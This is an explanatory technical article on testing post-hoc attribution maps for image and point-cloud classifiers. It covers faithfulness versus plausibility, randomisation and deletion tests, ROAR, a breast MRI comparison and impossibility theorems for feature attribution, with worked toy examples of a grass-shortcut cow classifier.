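# Testing post-hoc explanations of vision and 3D models: faithfulness, failure diagnosis and comparison with human perception

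## What post-hoc explanations are and what trusting one means

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced afterwards without changing the model. For image models, it is most often an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the output. Attribution maps are also called saliency maps or heatmaps, and software usually displays the scores as colours over the image. People want post-hoc explanations because modern neural networks have too many parameters for anyone to understand a decision by reading them. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, has 25 million learned parameters, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024).

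A classifier of farm photographs might label cows correctly and pass its tests even though its "cow" score depends mostly on grass, because nearly every cow in the training photographs stood on grass. Grass here is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. The accuracy figures don't reveal the problem until someone tests the classifier on a cow photographed elsewhere, such as on a beach. An engineer then has to find out what went wrong.

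A toy version with known insides makes it easier to judge the engineer's tools. Let $c$ be 1 if the cow is visible and 0 if something covers it, let $g$ be the same for the grass, and let the score be

$$f(c,g) = 0.1 + 0.2\,c + 0.6\,g.$$

The full photograph scores 0.9. Removing only the cow lowers the score to 0.7, while removing only the grass lowers it to 0.3. If the classifier answers "cow" whenever the score passes 0.5, it will label an empty meadow "cow" and miss the cow on the beach. From the formula in this example, we can tell that a correct map must show the grass three times as strongly as the cow, but real networks come with no such formula.

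### How the common methods compute their maps

The input gradient is the simplest tool. It measures how fast the class score changes when one pixel changes slightly and all the others stay put. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reached it by way of linear models, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

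$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, and the weights $w$ are the derivatives of that score at $I_0$. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network, as used in training. For the cow classifier, the highlighted pixels do not match the object's location, although Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one can expect them to.

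Gradient maps tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over places that seem to have nothing to do with the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative swings sharply between images that look identical to a person, and they proposed averaging the swings away. Their method adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes the gradient map $M_c$ for every noisy copy, and takes the mean:

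$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

They suggest a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and about 50 copies. They also concede that the noisy map might be the true one, since a network could in principle depend on pixels scattered across the image.

Gradient maps have another weakness that averaging does not fix. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but the engineer wants to know the effect of a large one, the presence or absence of the grass. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat once $x$ reaches 1. The gradient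 at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, and a gradient map would give no credit to the only input.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along a path. One picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, for photographs usually a black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input $x$. The attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

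In the one-variable network, starting from 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, the factor in front of the integral is zero for every black pixel, so the black patches of a Friesian cow get zero attribution even if the network relies on them. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same side effect in maps that multiply gradients by pixel values, using the example of a black ball on a white background.

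Grad-CAM starts further inside the network. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records where in the image the filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last such layer, where filters respond to things like object parts and the grid still keeps rough positions. For class $c$ with score $y^c$, they average the gradient over all $Z$ cells of each feature map $A^k$ to get one weight per map. They then add up the maps with those weights and set negative results to zero:

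$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For the VGG network, another standard classifier, this gives a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the feature maps lose resolution but tend to carry more information about the class than single-pixel gradients do. The last step removes evidence against the class. The result looks smooth because of the stretching, as Fel notes, so its smoothness is not evidence that the network itself uses the image smoothly.

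One can also leave gradients alone and cover things up. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey patch over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, as *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes. The occlusion score of a region is the drop it causes,

$$\Phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = x_0]}),$$

where $x_0$ is the filler. On the toy classifier this gives 0.2 for the cow and 0.6 for the grass. Occlusion needs no access to the network's insides, only the ability to run it, once per patch. But the network may never have met a photograph with a grey square in it, and then the drop could be a reaction to the square. There is also a blind spot. If either of two regions is enough on its own to keep the score up, covering one of them changes nothing, and both come out as unimportant.

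LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, covers several regions at once. As Fel describes it, the procedure cuts the image into patches, drops random selections of them, and fits a linear model to the scores that result. This linear model is the local surrogate, a simple stand-in for the network near one image. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{u} \pi(u)\,\big(f(x_u) - w_0 - w^\top u\big)^2 + \Omega(w).$$

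The vector $u$ marks each patch as kept (1) or removed (0), $x_u$ is the image with only the kept patches, $\pi(u)$ gives more weight to versions close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated surrogates. The weights $w$ become the map. A LIME map therefore describes the surrogate, and it describes the network only as far as the network behaves like a weighted sum near the original image.

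Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. In an image the features take the players' place. Imagine switching on $d$ features one after another in random order and noting how much the score rises when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

$$\Phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

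where $v(S)$ is the score with only the features in $S$ present. With 10,000 pixels the number of orders is astronomical, so anyone who applies this to images takes a sample of them or works with patches.

Other families include layer-wise relevance propagation, which propagates the score back through the network layer by layer; concept activation vectors, which test for human concepts in the network's internal activity; and influence functions, which estimate the effect of single training examples.

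### Why two correct maps can differ

On the toy classifier, the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all return 0.2 for the cow and 0.6 for the grass. They agree because the contributions add up, and they stop agreeing when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, the smaller number, while Shapley values split it evenly. The table adds results for the input gradient and occlusion, which are easy to work out by hand.

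| Method | Toy score: cow, grass | Smaller of two: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.2, 0.6 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.2, 0.6 | 1, 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.2, 0.6 | ½, ½ |

None of these rows contains an error. The methods measure different things, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring their own answer to the even split is somewhat subjective.

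Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, trace many disagreements back to choices that users rarely see: what the absence of a feature means, what the input is compared with, and which path or neighbourhood the calculation covers. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The cow example shows how much one assumption can change the result. To get $v(S)$ for "cow present, grass unknown", one can put a fixed filler where the grass was, as the table does, or average over the backgrounds that cows usually have. Suppose half of all photographs show a cow on grass and the other half show neither. The average score is then 0.5, and knowing about the cow alone lifts it to 0.9, because a cow implies grass. Knowing about the grass alone also lifts it to 0.9. The Shapley values are then 0.2 each, and the engineer sees a classifier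 that gives the cow and the grass equal weight. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two options agree only when the features are independent of each other. This choice therefore matters when diagnosing shortcuts, because a shortcut is by definition a feature that goes together with the real one.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

The engineer now has two maps of the same photograph, one bright on the cow and one bright on the grass, and has to decide which to trust. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility for language software, and the distinction applies equally well to images. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to a person, whatever the model did. Usefulness, which they treat separately, is how much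 the explanation improves a person's performance on a task, such as predicting the model's output or finding its fault.

The map on the cow is plausible, since anyone who had to justify the label would point to the same place, but it is unfaithful because the cow contributed 0.2 of the score and the grass 0.6. The map on the grass is faithful but looks wrong. An engineer in a hurry might well blame the explanation method and try others until one highlights the cow, discarding the map that reveals the model's fault. Fel describes the same problem with a network that uses grass to identify a cat. If researchers grade maps by their overlap with the cat, the method that correctly highlights the grass scores badly. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which deals with models that combine images and text, likewise warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the task.

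Plausibility is easily mistaken for faithfulness. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare their maps with, so they judged them partly by "visual coherence", which meant highlights on the object and none on the background. This is a standard of plausibility, and the cow map does better by it. The mistake is more serious when the stakes are higher. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because nothing in it would give the judge a reason to doubt it.

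Usefulness does not require faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system whose heatmap highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with these maps than without them, because highlighted punctuation warns them that the answer is wrong. Yet none of the maps reflect how the system reached its answer, and the punctuation maps are also implausible as explanations.

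A map can also be faithful without being useful. Suppose a different cow classifier depends on the brown colour of the hide. A faithful map then covers the animal and looks sensible, but an engineer who studies it will still expect the classifier to recognise a black cow. The map shows where the evidence lies but not what about that place matters, which Fel names as one likely reason why attribution maps fall short. Similarly, if a network really did use Smilkov and colleagues' scattered pixels, a map of them would be faithful but of little use to anybody.

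In the toy example, the formula shows which map is faithful. Nobody has such a formula for a real network, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who could would already understand the model and need no explanation. The evidence for faithfulness is therefore indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as a problem still open because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between models and tasks. For instance, removal tests delete the parts that a map ranks highest and measure the change in output. According to Jacovi and Goldberg's analysis, these tests assume that the parts contribute independently, which is true of the toy cow score but not of the smaller-of-two score.

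Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to judge faithfulness by degree instead of calling an explanation "faithful" or "unfaithful". An explanation simplifies the model, so it must misdescribe it somewhere, and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. It is more sensible to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. They also hold that users' performance is no evidence of faithfulness. That is right for their comma maps, where users only had to decide whether to accept an answer. It is less clearly right for forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output on new inputs. Someone who correctly predicts that the cow classifier will fail when the cow is on a beach has learned something true about it, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves mention forward simulation as one way to check whether an explanation matches a model's decisions.

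Researchers have not agreed on which property a saliency map should have. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, find it unclear whether a map should be faithful to the model, useful to its reader or in line with human reasoning. Agreement between a model and people is called human alignment, and it is a property of the model more than of the map. The cow classifier is poorly aligned, and a faithful map should show that.

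### Three diagnostic tasks

"Finding the fault" covers tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Fel lists uncovering biases, anticipating failures and debugging as separate goals of explanation. Selvaraju and colleagues also distinguish understanding individual failures from identifying bias in a dataset.

The easiest task is to confirm a shortcut that somebody already suspects. The engineer has heard that all the training photographs came from pastures, so they open a few dozen maps and check whether the grass is bright, which even a coarse map can show. If it is, the engineer can try an intervention, a deliberate change to the input or the network to see whether the output changes. In this case, they can cover the grass and run the classifier again.

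Discovering a shortcut that nobody suspects is much harder. The engineer has to look through maps for something odd without knowing what it would look like, and a map that highlights the animal will not look suspicious. Some shortcuts also have no location. If one camera with a slight yellow tint took all the cow photographs, the tint is in every pixel, so it will not make any region of the map stand out.

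A faithful map can also fail to explain a single error. The cow on the beach scores 0.3, and a correct map of that photograph gives 0.2 to the cow and nothing to the sand. The score is low because there is no grass, but the map can't show this because it only assigns credit to pixels in the picture. The map of the empty meadow is more useful because the grass is visible and gets all the credit. Errors also tend to raise a comparative question. Elisha and colleagues distinguish "why this class?" from "why this class and not that one?", and most maps address only the first. When the classifier calls a horse in a meadow a cow, the grass may have raised the "horse" score just as much as the "cow" score. The grass would then explain why "cow" scored high, but not why it scored higher than "horse".

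Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the others. An engineer who uses a heatmap to confirm a suspicion has already done the hardest part, forming the suspicion, without it.

### From pixels to 3D points

Many vision systems, such as those in cars, take in a point cloud instead of a photograph. A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D points sampled from surfaces, often by a LiDAR laser scanner. Shuffling the points doesn't change the object, and they come with no ready-made pixel grid for a sliding patch or a Grad-CAM map. A nearby car returns many points and a distant one only a handful, so a single point can matter a lot for the distant car and hardly at all for the nearby one. Removing points from a near object also makes it resemble a far one.

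The largest difficulty is choosing a baseline for point clouds. Sundararajan and colleagues could use a black image because it is a valid input that people also understand as the absence of objects, but point clouds have no obvious equivalent. Setting a point's coordinates to zero moves it to the origin, which may be the position of the scanner or the centre of the object. Deleting the point changes the number of points and leaves a hole, and holes help distinguish one shape from another. The input gradient needs no baseline, but as a derivative with respect to coordinates, it measures the effect of shifting a point slightly, while the engineer usually wants to know whether the point's presence mattered.

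## Randomising the model and removing pixels: two tests without human judges

Nobody can tell whether a map is faithful to the model by looking at it, so researchers use two tests that don't rely on human judgement. One randomises the model and checks whether the map changes. The other removes the pixels where the map is brightest and checks whether the model's score drops. Both tests have problems, and researchers have argued about them since 2018.

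### Randomising the weights

A map that describes a trained network should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built a test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a map for a photograph using a trained classifier, replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued down the network until no trained weights remained. At every stage they measured how similar the new map was to the original. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained.

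They randomised one of their classifiers, an Inception v3 model trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, in 17 stages. They used four measures of similarity between maps. Two compare how the maps rank the pixels, one using signed scores and the other using absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth correlates their edge directions. As a baseline for no similarity, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

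The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the randomisation went deeper. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomised. This method computes the input gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU in the backward pass, which produces a crisp image of the object that many people find convincing. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that image by a Grad-CAM map, was just as insensitive. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the object stayed visible, and how much the maps changed depended on the measure used.

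Adebayo and colleagues computed a Guided Backpropagation map for a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. They then randomised all the network's weights and computed the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor given the second map would have had no way of noticing that it came from a random network.

The paper uses a tiny network, with one 3×3 filter followed by a ReLU and a sum, to explain how a random network can produce such a tidy map. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring units are switched on. In a uniform area the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter contains random numbers. The map then resembles the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing method that involves no trained model.

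Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests as a stepping stone, not a verdict on existing methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which applies the tests to networks that locate objects, goes further. If a method's map stays similar after the model is randomised, the paper takes this as a sign that the method will not help debug a model.

### Three reasons to doubt the ranking

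Part of the original result came from displaying attributions as absolute values. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's value, measured from the baseline, by a weight. If a pixel of 0.8 has a weight of 0.5 before randomisation and −0.5 after it, its attribution goes from 0.4 to −0.4, but a map of absolute values shows no change. Black pixels get zero both times. A map without signs therefore keeps much of the photograph in it, whatever the weights are. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in 2018 that their method passes the test when the signs are kept.

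The result of the randomisation test also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on an empty background. A trained network has to use the digit, but a random network will also respond to it, because the image contains nothing else. Correct maps of the two networks could therefore look alike, and their similarity would not be evidence against the method that produced them. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

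They therefore designed tasks in which a correct map of the trained network has to look different from that of a random one. In one, they cut off the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits they had cut. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to the digits and trained one network to name the added shape and a second to name the digit. Both networks reached 99 per cent accuracy. They also placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. On all these tasks, Guided Backpropagation maps of the trained network looked clearly different from those of a random one. In the tasks with two objects, the maps also highlighted the correct object. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer it to Guided Backpropagation based on this test.

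They show only example maps, without similarity scores, but these are enough to refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. They don't show that the method can be trusted on the bone X-ray. An engineer with an ordinary task and an ordinary photograph may still get the same map from a trained network and a useless one.

Binder and colleagues challenge the randomisation test in another way, by comparing its results with those of a removal test on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the removal test, they replaced the 30 regions that a map ranked highest with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, whereas the randomisation test had ranked Guided Backpropagation below both of those methods.

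One cause is the similarity measure. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a term that compares their averages by a term that depends on how they vary together,

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+c},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero, and the whole product is close to zero as well. A method that ignores the network and draws random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks have statistics that resemble noise, so some of their good result may have nothing to do with sensitivity to the weights.

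The order of randomisation is another cause. Randomising the upper layers first leaves the lower layers working as before. If those lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map must leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16 when they randomised only the layers after layer 12. The maps still showed hats and the outline of a fish, and the lake and the grass stayed dark.

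Strong signals also tend to stay strong when weights are randomised. Two equally large groups of units may feed into the same neuron, with activations in one group at least five times as high as in the other. With random weights, the chance that both groups contribute positively and the weak one contributes more is then at most about 6 per cent, according to a theorem in the paper. In networks with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely alter the output, in which case a map that changed completely would be wrong.

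Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the map reacts, and object to ranking methods by how strongly it reacts. They suggest that randomising from the input upwards might be more informative, since it destroys the strong activations first. That seems a sensible use of the test. Their objection about the order of randomisation does not apply to the bone X-ray, where no layer kept its trained weights.

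### Deletion and insertion curves

Removal tests leave the trained network intact and alter the image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two that became popular in *RISE*, called deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, highest first, and records the class probability as they are removed. A good map should make the probability drop sharply early on, so a small area under the probability curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

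Suppose we divide the cow photograph from the beginning into five equal patches. The two grass patches each add 0.3 to the classifier's score, the two cow patches each add 0.1, and the sky patch adds nothing. An empty image scores 0.1. The grass map ranks the patches in the order grass, cow, sky, and the cow map ranks them cow, grass, sky.

| Patches deleted or inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
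|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, grass map | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Deletion, cow map | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Insertion, grass map | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Insertion, cow map | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

The area is measured under straight lines joining the points, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. For the first row this is $0.2 \times (0.45 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.34$. The grass map scores better than the plausible cow map both times, as it should. Insertion adds no information here because the contributions add up. It does add information when either of two regions is enough to keep the score high, because the score then doesn't drop during deletion until both regions are gone, but rises fully during insertion as soon as one is back.

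With a real network, both curves have the same weakness as occlusion. The score may fall because the filler is unfamiliar, not because the grass is missing. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) identifies this as an underlying problem with deletion and insertion tests. It applies equally when researchers delete laser points from a street scene or cover parts of a chest X-ray.

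### Retraining and filling in

Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, answered the objection with a protocol called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It replaces the top-ranked pixels of every image with a constant, trains a new network on the modified images so that the missing pixels are not unfamiliar to it, and measures its accuracy. If the accuracy falls, the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones could not supply. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that several attribution methods did about as well on this benchmark as a random ranking of the pixels.

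ROAR takes a lot of computing time. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and each share of removed pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels with three runs each, or 120 training runs in total. For this reason, it reports ROAR only for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, and not for ImageNet.

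A less obvious drawback of ROAR is that it tests retrained networks rather than the one the map was meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the score reflects how well a method finds the dataset's key features more than how a particular model uses them. If the cow classifier relies on grass because every cow in its training photographs stands on it, a map that highlights the grass is correct. But if the grass is removed from all the photographs, a retrained network will learn to recognise the cow instead. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR marks the correct map as a failure. Hooker and colleagues themselves note that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are gone. Shortcuts are often redundant in this way, so ROAR is a poor test of maps meant to reveal them.

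Blurry maps also have an advantage. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of the 2021 paper on predictive information, the retrained networks kept their original accuracy with up to 70 per cent of the pixels gone when Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation chose which to remove. Grad-CAM did much better, and slightly better than the paper's own method. Suspecting that Grad-CAM's smoothness was the reason, the researchers smoothed their own maps, and the difference disappeared. Smoothness probably helps because a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, which one large hole also removes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurriness in ROAR, and finds it in ROAD as well.

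ROAD, a later protocol, fills the holes with values estimated from the surrounding pixels instead of a constant colour, so that the damaged image looks less strange. The blurred patches of Binder and colleagues serve the same purpose by keeping a region's colours and removing its texture. Both methods test the original network rather than a retrained one. However, the filling can restore what the researcher meant to remove. For example, a hole cut in a meadow and filled in from its edges would look like meadow again. The output of a classifier that responds to green would hardly change, so the test would again make a correct map look wrong.

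### A breast MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested how much these choices matter in practice. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts from the public ODELIA dataset, each labelled as without lesion, benign or malignant, and split them by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their classifier was a transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and computes attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. It processed the scans slice by slice and combined the results. It classified 57 per cent of the test scans correctly, which is low for three classes, although it did better at separating malignant scans from the rest.

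Poolpol and colleagues compared seven explanation methods. They deleted patches in steps of 5 per cent and removed them in four ways. Three replaced the patch with "black" (an intensity far below any in the test scans), "white" (one far above any in the test scans) or the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's computation. They also compared deletion with insertion, the whole curve with its first 30 per cent, and maps for one class with maps averaged over all classes. They mention patch size and the choice between the predicted and the true class as further influences, but did not vary them.

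The table shows the area under the deletion curve for four of the methods and for a random order of patches. A smaller area is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

| Method | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
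| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The test is nearly useless with black patches, because all the methods lie within about 0.01 of the random order and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the same HiResCAM maps beat the random order by almost 0.1. Someone who had tried only black patches would have dismissed HiResCAM, even though the attention-masking results support it.

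The results of Poolpol and colleagues support a more modest claim than their conclusion that the rankings depend strongly on how one removes the patches. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the first two places in every column, and the differences between them are well within the confidence intervals. The removal method mostly changes the distance to the random order. The lower places are harder to judge, because the paper gives another method, GMAR, an area of 0.412 under attention masking in one table and 0.445 in another.

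The one real change in the insertion curves is that HiResCAM leads Grad-SAM by 0.583 to 0.525, whereas the two are practically equal in deletion. In the first 30 per cent of the deletion curve, Gradient Attention Rollout is narrowly ahead of Grad-CAM, but the difference is again within the uncertainty.

By far the largest change came from making the maps independent of class. Some attention methods produce one map per image, whatever the class, so for a fair comparison Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which moved it from joint first place to last, close to the random order. Some of this rise may be due to the averaging itself, which turns Grad-CAM into a different method, but it suggests that Grad-CAM's success depended on being given the class to explain.

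Elisha and colleagues normally blacked out pixels, but they also tried blurring, noise and other fillers, and found consistent trends across all of them. Their classifiers worked on ImageNet photographs, where black is an ordinary colour. In the MRI study, "black" was a value that no scan contained, so the network's reaction to it may have hidden every other effect. Attention masking avoids this problem, and Poolpol and colleagues prefer it partly because it separates the methods better. A wide separation makes a test easier to read, but it doesn't prove that the test is right. A transformer trained only on complete images may also react oddly when patches are missing.

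### Identical attributions, opposite behaviour

The problems so far concern the tests, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on the maps themselves. It considers whether the attribution of feature $j$ can tell a person what happens to the output $f(x)$ if that feature changes by at most $\delta$. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether more income would help, and an engineer might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

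The theorem covers methods with two properties. The first is completeness, familiar from Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline $\mu$ may now be a whole distribution of inputs:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X).$$

The other property is linearity. If the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, a feature's attribution must be the same as if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used form of Shapley values.

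Two functions of a single number are enough to see the problem. Let

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2,$$

with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. Now raise $x$ to 1.1. The first function rises to 1.1, while the second falls to $3.3 - 2.42 = 0.88$. It reached its peak of 1.125 at $x = 0.75$ and has been going down since. An applicant who took the positive attribution as advice to increase $x$ would do well with $f$ and harm themselves with $g$.

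The plain gradient is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so it gets the direction right. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always show whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, while complete and linear methods can't guarantee even this. A deletion test would not distinguish $f$ from $g$, because setting the feature to 0 makes both outputs fall from 1 to 0.

The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, there must be room to vary the feature around $x$, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes in question. A black image as the baseline easily satisfies this. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near $x$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can. Under these assumptions, one can construct a model with any chosen behaviour near $x$ and any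 chosen attribution. One fixes the curve near $x$ and bends it further away, where the baseline lies, until the difference in outputs matches the chosen attribution.

Suppose, then, that someone uses the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling". Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates at which they get each kind right, measured on the least favourable model. The theorem states that

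$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 and 0.5, and no use of the attribution can guarantee anything better.

This result concerns the worst case, and real networks are trained, not chosen by an adversary. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a proof and an experiment. For the simple models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that under a mild condition on the baseline the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but all five methods were near chance on images.

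The image result calls for some caution because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature and changed it by at most a tenth of its range. An engineer asking about the grass wants to know the effect of a much larger change to thousands of pixels at once. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment doesn't show how often attributions mislead at that scale. The theorem also doesn't cover simple models, such as the linear toy cow score, for which the attribution is correct and useful.

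Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For $g$, this means computing $g(1.1)$, and for the cow classifier, changing the grass and checking the score. This takes more computation than producing one map and requires knowing which change to try.

### A sign-language recogniser that passed both tests

Researchers now use these tests to support claims about their own models. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network on 10,874 images of 38 hand signs, and it recognised 96.37 per cent of the test images. To check that it used the hand and not the classroom behind it, they computed Grad-CAM maps and ran deletion, insertion and weight-randomisation tests. They reported that these confirm that the predictions follow the signing hand.

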